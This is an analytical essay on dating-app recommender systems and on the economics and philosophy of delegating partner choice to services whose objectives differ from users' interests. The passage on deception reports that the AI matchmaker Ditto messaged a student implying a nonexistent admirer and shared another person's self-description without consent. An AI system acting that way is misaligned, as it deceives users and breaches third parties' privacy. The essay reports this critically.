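# Delegating life-shaping decisions to recommender systems with other objectives: dating services as the main case

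## How dating services choose whom their users see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the options a person sees, such as products in a shop, clips on a video site or vacancies on a job board. On an online dating service, the options are other people. A large service has far more profiles than anyone could read, so its software chooses which ones to show each user and in what order, and users cannot choose people whose profiles they never see.

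People who use a dating service delegate part of a decision to the company that runs it, which narrows the choice of whom they might date and perhaps marry. The company has its own objective, the quantity it builds its system to increase, and it earns money from fees and attention. Whether delegating is good for the user depends a great deal on how the company narrows the choice.

### How common it is to meet online

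In January 2026 the American polling firm SSRS (2026) surveyed 2,012 adults and found that 37 percent had used a dating site or app, including 6 percent who were using one at the time. About half of people under 50 had tried one, compared with a fifth of those aged 50 or over. Half of those who had ever used one, or roughly 18 percent of all adults, said they had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there. That share varies between polls, and was 42 percent of users two years earlier. In a similar survey in 2019, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 12 percent of adults had married or been in a committed relationship with someone they met through a dating service.

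The share who met through a dating site or app is higher among recent newlyweds. In The Knot's *Real Weddings Study 2026* (2026), a third of 10,474 US couples who married in 2025 had met that way, compared with 14 percent through friends and 12 percent at school. The Knot recruited the couples from members of its wedding websites, so the sample isn't random. Its figures for the three previous years, in *Where Do Most People Meet Their Spouse?*, were between 27 and 29 percent, and the jump to a third may be partly due to who answered.

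In Britain, dating apps account for about one in five relationships among people in their thirties. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,882 Britons in July and found that apps accounted for one in nine relationships across all ages, behind work and mutual friends. Older dating websites account for another 5 percent, according to Global Dating Insights' *YouGov* (2026), a trade-press summary of the same survey. The all-ages figures include many couples who met before swiping apps existed, since almost half of current British relationships have lasted more than 20 years.

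Early dating sites relied on questionnaires. OkCupid, founded in 2004, asked users a wide range of multiple-choice questions and which answers they wanted from a partner, as the business researcher Anh Luong recounts in *Why we've fallen out of love with dating apps*. Tinder, launched in 2012, made it standard to view one profile at a time and swipe right for yes or left for no. Its filters cover only basics such as distance and gender, and *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2025) notes that users must therefore swipe through many profiles before they find one they want. Over roughly the same years, online dating overtook friends and family as a way to meet. About 39 percent of heterosexual couples in a 2017 survey said they had met online, compared with 22 percent in 2009, according to research by the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld reported in Stanford News (2019).

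### From the pool to the screen

Companies rarely publish how their ranking works. One exception is CoupLink, a Japanese service with over 1.5 million cumulative users. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues describe its system in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026). They call the process entirely standard, and it is a good guide to how other services work.

Suppose a man named Ken opens the app in the evening. The service has already removed the women who fall outside its eligibility conditions, such as those who live too far away or differ too much in age. For each woman who remains, it estimates four probabilities:

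- that Ken will use the recommendation feature the next day;
- that he will like her profile if he sees it;
- that she will log in within the next seven days;
- that she will return his like once she sees it.

It then multiplies them. In symbols, if λ is a person's chance of logging in, α the chance that Ken (*i*) likes the woman (*j*), and β the chance that she likes him back, the pair's score is

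δ<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> × α<sub>ij</sub> × λ<sub>j</sub> × β<sub>ij</sub>

The score is the probability that showing her to Ken ends in a match. Two users match when each has said yes to the other in the app, and on CoupLink they can then exchange messages. Sekiya and colleagues call this a "date", although the two users have not yet met. The women with the highest scores go on Ken's list. He sees a fixed number of them, one at a time, and likes or skips each. He could also search by hand, but CoupLink uses predicted preferences there too.

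The estimates come from gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small branching rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. CoupLink trains them on users' registration details and logs of their later activity. A common measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. CoupLink's models score 0.92 for the man's login, 0.91 for his like, 0.86 for the woman's login and 0.80 for her like in return. These are strong results for predicting logins and likes, but they don't measure how well the models predict attraction in person or a lasting relationship.

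Ken's likes and skips go into the logs, the company updates its models daily, and his next list reflects what he did. An app can therefore come to override what its users say they want. Luong gives the example of someone who states an interest in a wide range of ages but has tended to swipe right within a narrower one. The app may then recommend mostly people in the narrower range. The swipes may reveal the person's real preference, if the wider range was stated out of politeness, but they can also mislead, because users can respond only to the people the service shows them. If the model underestimates Ken's interest in older women, he will see few of them, and the logs will contain little that could correct the estimate.

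### Two people have to say yes

A film recommendation succeeds if the viewer enjoys the film. Two-sided recommendation (recommending people to people) succeeds only if both people consent, so a list of the people a user would like best can be a poor one. For example, the service might show Ken any of three women. The probabilities in this example are invented, and it ignores logins for now.

| Candidate | Chance that Ken likes her | Chance that she likes him back | Product | Rank by Ken's liking | Rank by product |
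|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 | 3 |
| Mei | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 |
| Yui | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3 | 2 |

If the service ranks profiles only by how likely Ken is to like them, Aya comes first, but profiles like hers produce a match about once in 33 showings, compared with about once in eight for profiles like Mei's. Accounting for logins can change the order again. If Mei has a 50 percent chance of opening the app this week and Yui a 90 percent chance, their scores become 0.06 and 0.09, and Yui moves to the top.

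The product measures how likely a match is, but not how much the match would be worth. If Ken would value a match with Aya five times as highly as one with Mei, Aya should rank above Mei, since five times 0.03 is 0.15, which is more than 0.12. CoupLink's score has no term for this, so it counts every match the same.

Sekiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of ranking matters. They drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the distribution of CoupLink's predictions and assumed that each man looks at 25 profiles a day. When they ranked by the man's liking alone, the average man sent 4.2 likes a day and got 0.22 matches. When they ranked by the full product, he sent 3.5 likes and got 0.35 matches, about 60 percent more. A team that judged its system by likes would have kept the ranking that produced fewer matches. Likes are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters,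 and matches are in turn a proxy for whatever Ken hopes will follow.

### Popular users and scarce attention

Ranking by the product puts some women on many men's lists because they are widely liked, log in often and readily return likes. These women can't hold a real conversation with all the men they match with, while other women hardly appear on anyone's list.

To estimate the loss, Sekiya and colleagues assume that a woman with several matches in a day picks one at random to take further. If she can expect μ matches that day, each counts as (1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>)/μ of a match. This factor is 0.63 for a woman who expects one match and 0.20 for a woman who expects five. A match is surely worth less when the woman has more of them, though people don't choose partners at random and the researchers say they want only a transparent discount. The discount reduces the simulation's 0.35 matches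 per man to 0.23.

The remedy is to limit how many men's lists each woman can appear on. The software goes through all possible pairs from the highest score to the lowest, adding the woman to the man's list unless his list is full or she has reached her limit. A limit of 40 lowered the number of matches slightly, to 0.34 per man, and raised the discounted number to 0.24. A limit of 25 was too tight because it reduced matches further without improving the discounted number.

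CoupLink then tried a refined version that limits the likes or matches a woman can expect, rather than the number of lists she appears on. It ran in Kanto, Japan's most populous region, with two other regions for comparison. Likes rose, but across all women the chance of getting a match hardly changed and messaging fell. The researchers found a clear rise in the chance of a match and in discounted matches only after they excluded the busiest 0.1 percent of cases (each case is one woman on one day). This is weaker evidence than a gain across all women would have been, but there was a reason for the exclusion, because those few women drew a disproportionate share of the likes and very few of those likes led to conversation.

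Ken's list therefore depends on other users as well as on him. A service that limits exposure will sometimes withhold a woman he would have liked, and who might have liked him, because it has already shown her to as many other men as its limit allows.

### Who owns the services and how they earn money

At the end of 2026 the largest dating company is Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. It took in $853.1 million in the second quarter, according to StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026), and was still listed on Nasdaq when it announced its third-quarter results in November (Match Group, 2026). Its main rival, Bumble, had 3.2 million paying users in the second quarter and agreed in October to a $1.3 billion buyout by the investment firm Ithaca Holdings, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Bumble to go private in $1.3 billion deal*. Shareholders have given the required approval, and either side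 may withdraw if the sale hasn't closed by 12 July 2027, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the regulatory filing, *Bumble to be acquired by Ithaca for $6.05/share* (2026). Grindr, which mainly serves gay men, is a separate company, and Meta owns Facebook Dating. Tinder has the widest reach in the United States. Among people who told SSRS they had ever dated online, 48 percent had used Tinder, compared with 30 percent each for Plenty of Fish and Facebook Dating, 27 percent for Bumble and 21 percent for Hinge.

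Most of these services are free to join, and a minority of paying users covers the cost for everyone else. Add-ons usually cost $15 to $50, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026). Grindr charges $120 a month for Edge, a tier in which AI evaluates how compatible two profiles are and recommends dates. Fewer than 10 percent of Grindr's users subscribe, but they bring in more than 80 percent of its revenue.

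Services also let users pay for a higher ranking so that more people see their profiles. Each place a user buys near the top of a list pushes other profiles further down, where fewer people will see them, and the person reading the list may have no way to tell which profiles got there on their predicted merits. The remaining source of income is advertising, which lets a company earn money from people who never pay, as long as they keep looking at the screen.

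Advertising income grows with engagement, which is how much people use the service (logins, swipes, messages, time spent). Subscription income grows with retention, the share of users who are still active after a given time, at least until a subscriber finds a partner and stops paying. Services can also track matches in order to increase income. Sekiya and colleagues report that CoupLink treats a user's chance of getting at least one match as one of its most important indicators, because it has a large effect on satisfaction and retention.

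Many users want more than a match, but two people who match may never write to each other or meet. A date may not lead to a relationship, and someone who deletes the app may not be doing so because of one. A successful exit is when a user leaves because they have found what they came for. In SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026), 58 percent of people who had used a service said their main reason was to find an exclusive romantic partner, 20 percent said it was to have something fun or interesting to do, and 8 percent said it was casual sex. Someone who joins for fun may not have an exit in mind.

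The company records every match but cannot observe the dates that follow, and an inactive account looks much the same whether its owner has moved in with someone or given up. Even if the company learned that a former user now has a partner, it would not know from that alone whether the couple met through its service. Pew Research Center's *Online Dating Topline* (2023) reports that in July 2022, 40 percent of Americans who had a partner and had ever tried online dating had met that partner through a dating site or app, while the rest had met theirs some other way.

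## What it means to delegate a life decision to a misaligned service

Economists study delegation as a relation between a principal, who lives with the result of a decision, and an agent, who knows more about the options and makes or prepares the choice. For example, an investor is the principal and a financial adviser is the agent. On a dating service, the user is the principal and the company is the agent, acting through its recommender system. Delegation is misaligned when the agent's objective differs from the principal's interest.

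Bengt Holmström began the formal study of delegation to a misaligned agent in the late 1970s with work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), he counts delegated decisions among the common cases of moral hazard, where one party can't see the other's actions and those actions affect how likely each outcome is. In the standard model of delegation, the principal can't pay the agent by results, which would make their conflict of interest easier to manage. She can only fix a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks its favourite, as Alonso and Matouschek explain in *Optimal delegation* (2008). For instance, a head office might let a local manager invest any amount up to a limit.

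On a dating service the roles are reversed, and the company draws up the set of options while the user picks one or none. This is closer to what economists call veto delegation, in which the principal can accept the agent's proposal or fall back on an outside option. For Ken, the CoupLink user from the earlier examples, the outside option might be another app, an introduction from a friend, or staying single for now.

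### Who really decides

Ken keeps the right to say no to anyone, but that right doesn't give him control over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows little about the proposals and the subordinate's aims aren't too far from hers, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate recommends, because her own choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

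In their model the principal learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal takes her favourite option, worth *B*. An uninformed one approves the agent's favourite, which is worth only α*B* to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two parties' preferences agree. Leaving aside the cost of gathering information, the principal can expect

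*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose Ken has a 10 percent chance of working out for himself who would suit him, the service has an 80 percent chance, α is 0.5 and *B* is 1. His expected payoff is 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46, and the service has real authority in 72 percent of cases. Doubling his own chance to 20 percent would raise his expected payoff to 0.52, while raising α to 0.9 instead would bring it to 0.75. With these invented numbers, Ken would gain much more from a better-aligned service than from doing more research himself.

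Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to the agent. A user with thousands of profiles within range is overloaded from the start. He also has less control than the boss in their model, who can pick any project once she is informed, because he can pick only from the list the service gives him.

Park (2026) similarly argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that when firms take advice from commercial language models, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park adds that an ordinary principal can redesign an agent's incentives and monitoring, while a firm that rents a model cannot change what the vendor trained into it. Users of dating services are in much the same position, since they can adjust their filters but have no say in which quantity the company tries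 to increase.

The veto still helps the principal. Some agents want the same thing regardless of what is best for the principal, as a company might if it only wants Ken to renew his subscription. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show that letting such an agent choose from a range of options gives the principal no benefit from the agent's knowledge. If the principal can refuse, the agent has a reason to propose something acceptable. On a dating service, however, users judge whether a match is acceptable from a profile.

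### Misalignment, incompetence, deception and bad luck

Misalignment is only one of several possible causes of a bad match. Suppose the service's model correctly predicts that Ken would be happier with Mei than with Aya, but the service shows him Aya first because she has paid for a higher place. The software worked as intended, but the company built it to do something other than find the best partner for Ken.

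An incompetent service pursues the right objective but makes mistakes, such as underestimating Ken's interest in older women. Better data and models would reduce such mistakes, but they wouldn't fix misalignment and could make it worse, since a more accurate system is also better at pursuing the wrong objective.

A misaligned service can steer its users just by choosing whom to show them, without making any false statements. Deception, by contrast, means causing a false belief. Bwog's *No One Has A Crush On You, But You Knew That* (2026), an article on a student news site at Columbia University, describes a text message from Ditto, an AI matchmaking service for students, implying that the writer had an admirer. The writer filled in Ditto's questionnaire and then questioned its chatbot. The chatbot's answers indicated that no match had taken place, and that Ditto had used old questionnaire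 data to find someone who might suit the writer and had sent that person's self-description without the person's knowledge. The chatbot may be unreliable about the company's own procedures.

A bad outcome is bad luck if the service had the right aim and predicted as well as anyone could have. For example, Ken and Mei get on well, but a month later her employer moves her to another continent.

A single bad match rarely shows whether a service is misaligned, incompetent or just unlucky. Marie Lansley, a user in San Francisco, waited weeks for the AI matchmaker Known to find her a match, who turned out not to be her type, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). Known may have predicted badly, or it may have made a sensible prediction that happened to be wrong. It also charges US$15 for a meeting, so it has a reason to arrange one even when it has no good candidate.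 These explanations are easier to tell apart across thousands of users, because bad luck averages out while a misaligned service's errors tend to make the company money. An incompetent service's errors can also follow a pattern, but not one that reliably benefits the company.

### When information outweighs bias

People often benefit from relying on a biased expert, because the expert knows things they don't. A simple model shows when the bias cancels that benefit.

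Suppose the choice comes down to one number, such as how soon a partner should want to settle down. The best value for a particular user is θ, which varies across users with an average of 0 and variance *S*. If the user ends up with a partner at *a*, the loss is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. A user with no idea of their own θ does best to choose the average, with an expected loss of *S*.

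Now suppose the service can foresee a share *R* of the variance. Then θ = *s* + ε, where *s* is the part it foresees, with variance *RS*. The rest, ε, averages zero, has variance (1 − *R*)*S* and is unrelated to *s*. A service that wanted only the best for the user would choose *s*. A biased one chooses *s* + *b*. It might lean towards people who are in no hurry to settle down, for example, because their dates keep subscribing for longer. It misses the user's best value by

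*s* + *b* − θ = *b* − ε

Squaring this and taking the average gives *b*² + (1 − *R*)*S*, since the cross term −2*b*ε averages zero. Choosing uninformed costs *S*, so delegating pays only if (1 − *R*)*S* + *b*² is less than *S*, which simplifies to

*RS* > *b*²

With *S* = 1, the bias is in units of one standard deviation. Suppose, for illustration, that the service can foresee 5 percent of the variance; how much anyone can foresee about two strangers is an empirical question. An unbiased service would reduce the user's expected loss from 1 to 0.95. With a bias of 0.2, the loss is 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99, so delegating is still slightly better than choosing uninformed. With a bias of 0.3, it is 0.95 + 0.09 = 1.04, so delegating is worse. The break-even bias is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the service could foresee half of the variance, its bias could reach about 0.7 before delegating became worse than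 choosing uninformed.

The result also holds without squared losses. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give an example with a yes-or-no choice. Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she averages 2 if she always opens it. Bob is better informed because he knows one value the box does not contain. But his payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, at random, so he opens some boxes he should leave shut and leaves some good ones unopened. Alice averages 1.92 if she lets Bob decide, so she does better to rely on her own judgement.

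In Holmström's classical case, the agent foresees everything. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates this case for a θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the principal ignores the agent, her expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets an agent with a bias of 0.3 choose freely, her expected loss is slightly higher, at 0.09. Setting a ceiling of 0.7 on the agent's choice reduces it to 0.054. Delegation with the best ceiling is better than ignoring the agent up to a bias of 0.5, compared with about 0.29 when the agent chooses freely.

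A dating filter, such as a maximum distance or age, is a ceiling of this sort. It can turn a bad delegation into a good one, but only for qualities that the app lets users filter by and that people state truthfully. Few apps could reliably filter for kindness, for example.

Users who know very little about what suits them have some reason to tolerate a larger bias. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who can't say how likely the different values of θ are and judges each rule by its worst case. If a fully informed agent's bias is at most 0.5, the best fixed rule is to leave the choice entirely to the agent. Otherwise, it is to take the midpoint. The tolerance is wide because a principal who always picks the midpoint instead of delegating can miss by half the scale.

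### What the condition omits

The most important omission is the access a service gives users to people they wouldn't otherwise meet. The comparison assumes that users could have chosen among the same people without the service, and most couldn't. Ken would never have come across most of the women on CoupLink without the app.

Herrmann and colleagues call this the agent's reach. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five. One of Bob's extra boxes is worth 2.5 on average and the other is always worth 5. If each box is equally likely to turn up, Alice averages 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through Bob, so she would gain even if he charged her a fee of 1. An agent who worked against her could still be worth using if his worst option were better than her best. Greater reach can also do harm if the extra options are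 bad.

If *A* is the value, in the same units as before, of meeting people the user would never otherwise have met, the condition becomes *A* + *RS* > *b*². In the example that failed the original condition, with a bias of 0.3 and 5 percent of the variance predicted, the service is worth using if *A* is above 0.04.

However, Ken gets access to partners from the service's pool of members, and the bias comes from how the service selects among them. Joining can therefore be a good decision for him even if the service orders its list badly for him. We can ask whether dating apps have helped people by comparing Ken's life with the app to his life without it. But to find out whether the recommender system serves him, we should compare the list he gets with another list the company could have drawn from the same members. A large pool can leave Ken better off than he would be without the app even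 when the ranking serves him poorly, so a company's marriages don't show whether its ranking is good for its members.

The model also reduces a partner to one number. When several qualities matter, a principal can sometimes set limits on their combination. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that linking two decisions with such a limit preserves some value in delegation however large the agent's bias, because the agent must give up some of what it wants in one decision to get more in the other. This requires a principal who can impose the limit, but dating users have only the filters that the company provides.

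Other gaps are harder to close with mathematics. Users have to guess both *b* and *R*. The formula counts only one person's losses, though every recommendation also affects the person being recommended. It also assumes the best choice is fixed in advance, although a long relationship can change what a person wants.

### Why a partner differs from a film

A viewer who lets a streaming service choose a film can judge the result the same evening and soon try again. Choosing a partner is life-shaping in the sense used here because people do it rarely, find it hard to reverse, wait a long time to see the result, and never learn how life with another partner would have gone. Most people settle down with only a few partners in a lifetime. Leaving a marriage can bring years of distress and the loss of a home, and it may take a decade to find out whether the choice was good.

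These features remove the usual protection against a bad adviser, which is experience. Herrmann and colleagues describe how a principal could learn when to delegate by sometimes delegating, sometimes deciding alone, recording the results and moving towards whichever does better. In their preliminary simulations, this method converges on the best policy, but they add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

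In the earlier example, with a bias of 0.3, the average loss is 1.04 from delegating and 1.00 from choosing alone, but individual outcomes vary widely. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a user who judged only by how well each relationship turned out would need about 10,000 relationships of each kind before the difference exceeded two standard errors. If the user could also see in which direction each partner had missed the ideal, about 40 of each would be enough. No user has that many marriages to compare, but a company with a million members, or a researcher with access to its records, could compare far more.

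Swipes are frequent, free and easily forgotten, and the company learns the result of each one within seconds. The life-shaping decision builds up from thousands of them. The company therefore quickly gets plenty of evidence about what users like, while users have to wait much longer for even a little evidence about whether relying on the company was wise.

### How much users hand over in 2026

With a ranked list like CoupLink's, the user still has to compare people and decide whom to like. Newer services leave less of this work to the user. Sataua reported in *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (2026) that even established apps are rethinking the swipe. Several start-ups have dropped it.

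Known begins with an interview. Lansley talked for about 15 minutes with an AI voice that asked about her upbringing, her past relationships and whether she wanted something serious. Her match came with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. The summary may help a user decide, but the company that wrote it also chose the match, and Lansley had no other candidate for comparison.

Ditto goes further and arranges the date. KTVU's *UC Berkeley dropouts launch dating service to 'kill Tinder with AI'* describes a service with no swiping and no messaging beforehand. It can pair students each week with others at their own university, as Chang reported from the University of Miami in *A new way to find a match* (2026). Users still supply their own information, and the form can distort it. The Bwog writer repeatedly had to pick the most attractive of four AI-generated faces. The "none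 of these" option stopped working after four uses in a row, so someone with no preferred physical type had to invent one.

Singapore's government is running a pilot called FirstDate for government workers aged 21 to 35, which shows each user one match at a time. According to *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (Fullerton, 2026), it uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which works from ranked lists of preferences. People on one side propose to their first choice. Each person on the other side keeps the best proposal so far and declines the rest, and anyone declined proposes to the next name on their list. When the proposals stop, no two people both prefer each other to their assigned partners. This guarantee depends on how accurate the lists are, and people who have never met can't rank each other from experience, so a scheme like this has to infer their preferences from what they say about themselves.

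| Service | What it chooses | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| CoupLink | The day's profiles and their order | Whom to like; searching by hand |
| Known | A match, with written reasons | Whether to pay to meet |
| Ditto | A person and a date | Whether to go |
| FirstDate | One match at a time | Whether to pursue it |

The right to refuse becomes harder to use as the list gets shorter. Skipping one profile out of 25 takes Ken a second, while turning down Ditto's choice may mean waiting another week. A user with one candidate also has no others to compare, so a poor selection is harder to notice.

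Delegating more of the decision doesn't in itself make the delegation more misaligned. A service that picks one person a week could serve the user's interests while one with an endless list works against them. Government services can be misaligned too. Fullerton suggests that Singapore is acting because of its low birth rate, with 29,864 babies born in 2025 to a population of just over six million. If so, a user who wants a partner but no children has a different aim from the scheme's. Fullerton reported in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* that Tokyo's official app has led to at least 285 marriages since September 2024. That is encouraging, but we can't tell how well the app selects partners without knowing how many people used it and how many would have married anyway.

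The newest entrant is Overtone, an AI matchmaker from Justin McLeod, who founded Hinge and left at the end of 2025. It is due to launch in some places later in 2026 and is meant to offer "highly curated introductions" without profiles or feeds. Hinge's owner, Match Group, has bought a stake in Overtone.

### The argument against misaligned delegation

The worry about these services is an argument with four premises:

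1. Users rely on the service's selection and cannot check it.
2. The service knows something useful about who would suit them.
3. Its objective departs from their interest.
4. The departure makes their outcomes worse.

If all four are true, users are losing something the service could have given them from its existing members, and they have no good way to find out.

The premise about reliance is partly a matter of degree. Someone who uses three apps and also meets people through friends relies less on any one selection than someone whose only dates come from Ditto.

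The premise about knowledge is easy to overlook because critics of dating apps seldom want to credit them with much insight. But a company that can't recognise a good partner for Ken can't deliberately withhold one from him. It could still harm him by favouring certain kinds of people, but the more serious accusation, that it knows of a better partner and shows him someone else, requires *R* to be above zero. A company that advertises how well its system predicts compatibility is itself asserting this premise.

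A company's objective can also differ from users' interest without hurting them. A company may care only about subscriptions and find that happy couples are its best advertising. Then α is close to 1, and the list it would choose for profit is nearly the list Ken would want. Evidence about pricing, or about what a company trains its models to predict, can therefore show that the objectives differ, but not that anyone is worse off. Showing harm requires comparing what happens to similar users when the service selects for them in different ways.

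## What counts as a user's interest in finding a partner

Comparing how users fare under different selections requires a definition of user welfare. Here it means how well a user's life goes as a result of using the service, not how much they use it. A company can't observe this directly, so it has to rely on what users click on, what they say they want, how satisfied they are later, or what they would endorse on reflection, and these can conflict.

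### What users click on

The case for using clicks to measure what users want is that people don't always act on the preferences they state. Someone may say on a questionnaire that looks don't matter and then skip every plain-looking person. Clicks are also available immediately and for all users. Using them this way relies on an assumption economists call revealed preference, which is that people choose what they prefer, so their choices show what they want.

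Suppose Ken opens the app at eleven, meaning to look for ten minutes, and is still swiping at one. He chose every swipe but regrets the evening. His preferences are inconsistent because what he chooses in the moment conflicts with what he wants overall. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, though the guest may hope someone moves it out of reach.

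Their model is about posts and videos, and it assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy. Any harm in it therefore comes from misreading users, not from greed. The user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and sees items one at a time:

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for what the impulsive self will do there.
2. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* on average. It also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.
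3. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next one. Only if it doesn't can the reflective self choose to leave.

The user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average while interested, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that come another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs *W*. This gives

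expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

To see how the two come apart, set *W* at 1 and *v* at 1.5.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Still more tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Longest session | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
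| Too tempting | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |
| More interesting instead | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The platform sees only the number of items in a session, and a session of 14 items can mean a welfare of either 1 or 7. If the platform keeps making its content more tempting for as long as sessions grow, it ends up at 15 items, where the user gets nothing out of the visit. If it goes one step further, the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever temptation is the only thing that varies.

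Temptation can raise welfare, because tempting content can also be better content. If *v* rises by 0.4 times *p*, welfare increases from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero just below a *p* of 0.9, where sessions are again longest.

Swiping fits this mechanism well, since the next profile appears as soon as the user has dealt with the last. But how much people use a dating service is an even worse guide to their welfare, because a user who stops coming may have found a partner, whereas in the model they have decided that the visit isn't worth it. The model also calls for caution because it assumes that a user's welfare is what their reflective self prefers. That seems right for potato chips but is less obvious for attraction, since a person can approve of someone on reflection and not feel attracted to them.

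### What they say they want

Asking users what they want takes account of their considered preferences and treats them as the authority on their own lives. Only Ken, for example, knows whether he is looking for a wife or for company at weekends.

How far a user's stated wishes settle what is in his interest depends on whether he has a clear preference to state. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein studies nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. His paper *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (2017) separates people who have clear preferences before the nudge, people who have a self-control problem, and people whose preferences the nudge creates. Stated wishes are a good guide for someone who knows what he wants, even if he keeps swiping later at night than he means to.

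They work badly when the person had no preference to begin with. Suppose Ken is 24 and has never lived with anyone, and a form asks how ambitious his partner should be. He ticks a box because the form requires it, much as the student filling in Ditto's questionnaire had to invent a physical type. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) ask whether people facing life-changing choices have any preferences on which to base them.

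If users don't already have preferences, the order of a list may create them. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) discusses experiments by the psychologists Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji, in which people tended to prefer the first salesperson they met and the first of two products they saw in quick succession. None of the experiments he describes involved choosing a partner. But if the order of dating profiles has the same effect, a company could create a preference, record it, and then take credit for satisfying it.

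Given the limits of this evidence, I think people's stated aims deserve more weight than the traits they say they want in a partner, because a person can know whether he wants children without having met anyone.

 Even aims can change, however, and a relationship is one of the things that change them.

### How satisfied they are later

The case for waiting to ask Ken until he is 34 is that he will know by then how life with Mei has gone, whereas at 24 he is guessing. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed judging nudges in a similar way, by whether the people who were steered consider themselves better off afterwards.

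The difficulty is that the person may have changed between choosing and answering. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes what they care about at the core. Her example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they are judging it by what they care about now that they are vampires.

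On her account, people usually make big personal choices by imagining each future and asking which would be better. How good a future is depends partly on what living it would be like, and people can't know that in advance for a new kind of experience. The experience may also change their preferences, so they don't know what they will want once they have had it. They therefore lack the information they need to choose by comparing futures.

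Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the second half of this problem decades earlier in *Opting*, an essay from 1984/85. She picks out decisions with four features: they transform a person's core beliefs and desires, they cannot be reversed, the person knows both of these things, and the person goes on measuring their life against the option they rejected. We judge whether a choice is rational by the chooser's beliefs and desires, which she calls the rationality base. A big decision replaces that base, so the same choice can seem right judged by the old base and wrong judged by the new one, or the reverse.

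Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He had a child, became boring and was happy. On whether he chose rightly, the paper asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

Later satisfaction is therefore too easy a test. Suppose Ken doesn't want children and the service steers him towards women who do. He becomes a father, adores the child and rates the service highly. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a version of his argument for the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew notes that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass if the person came to treasure the result. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein accept that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way.

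One reply is that people know more beforehand than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several versions. Harman and Krishnamurthy argue that related experience counts, so someone who has cared for a much younger sibling knows something about parenthood. By the same reasoning, Ken's past relationships tell him something about marriage. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe, and it is reasonable to look without knowing what one will see. Paul answers that someone choosing this way relies on other people's valuations, when the choice should be authentically their own.

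Moss argues that statistical testimony about other people is a guide to your own case only if you can rule out belonging to some group that it doesn't fit. If a dating service reports that nine in ten of its couples are happy, Ken still has to know whether he resembles them.

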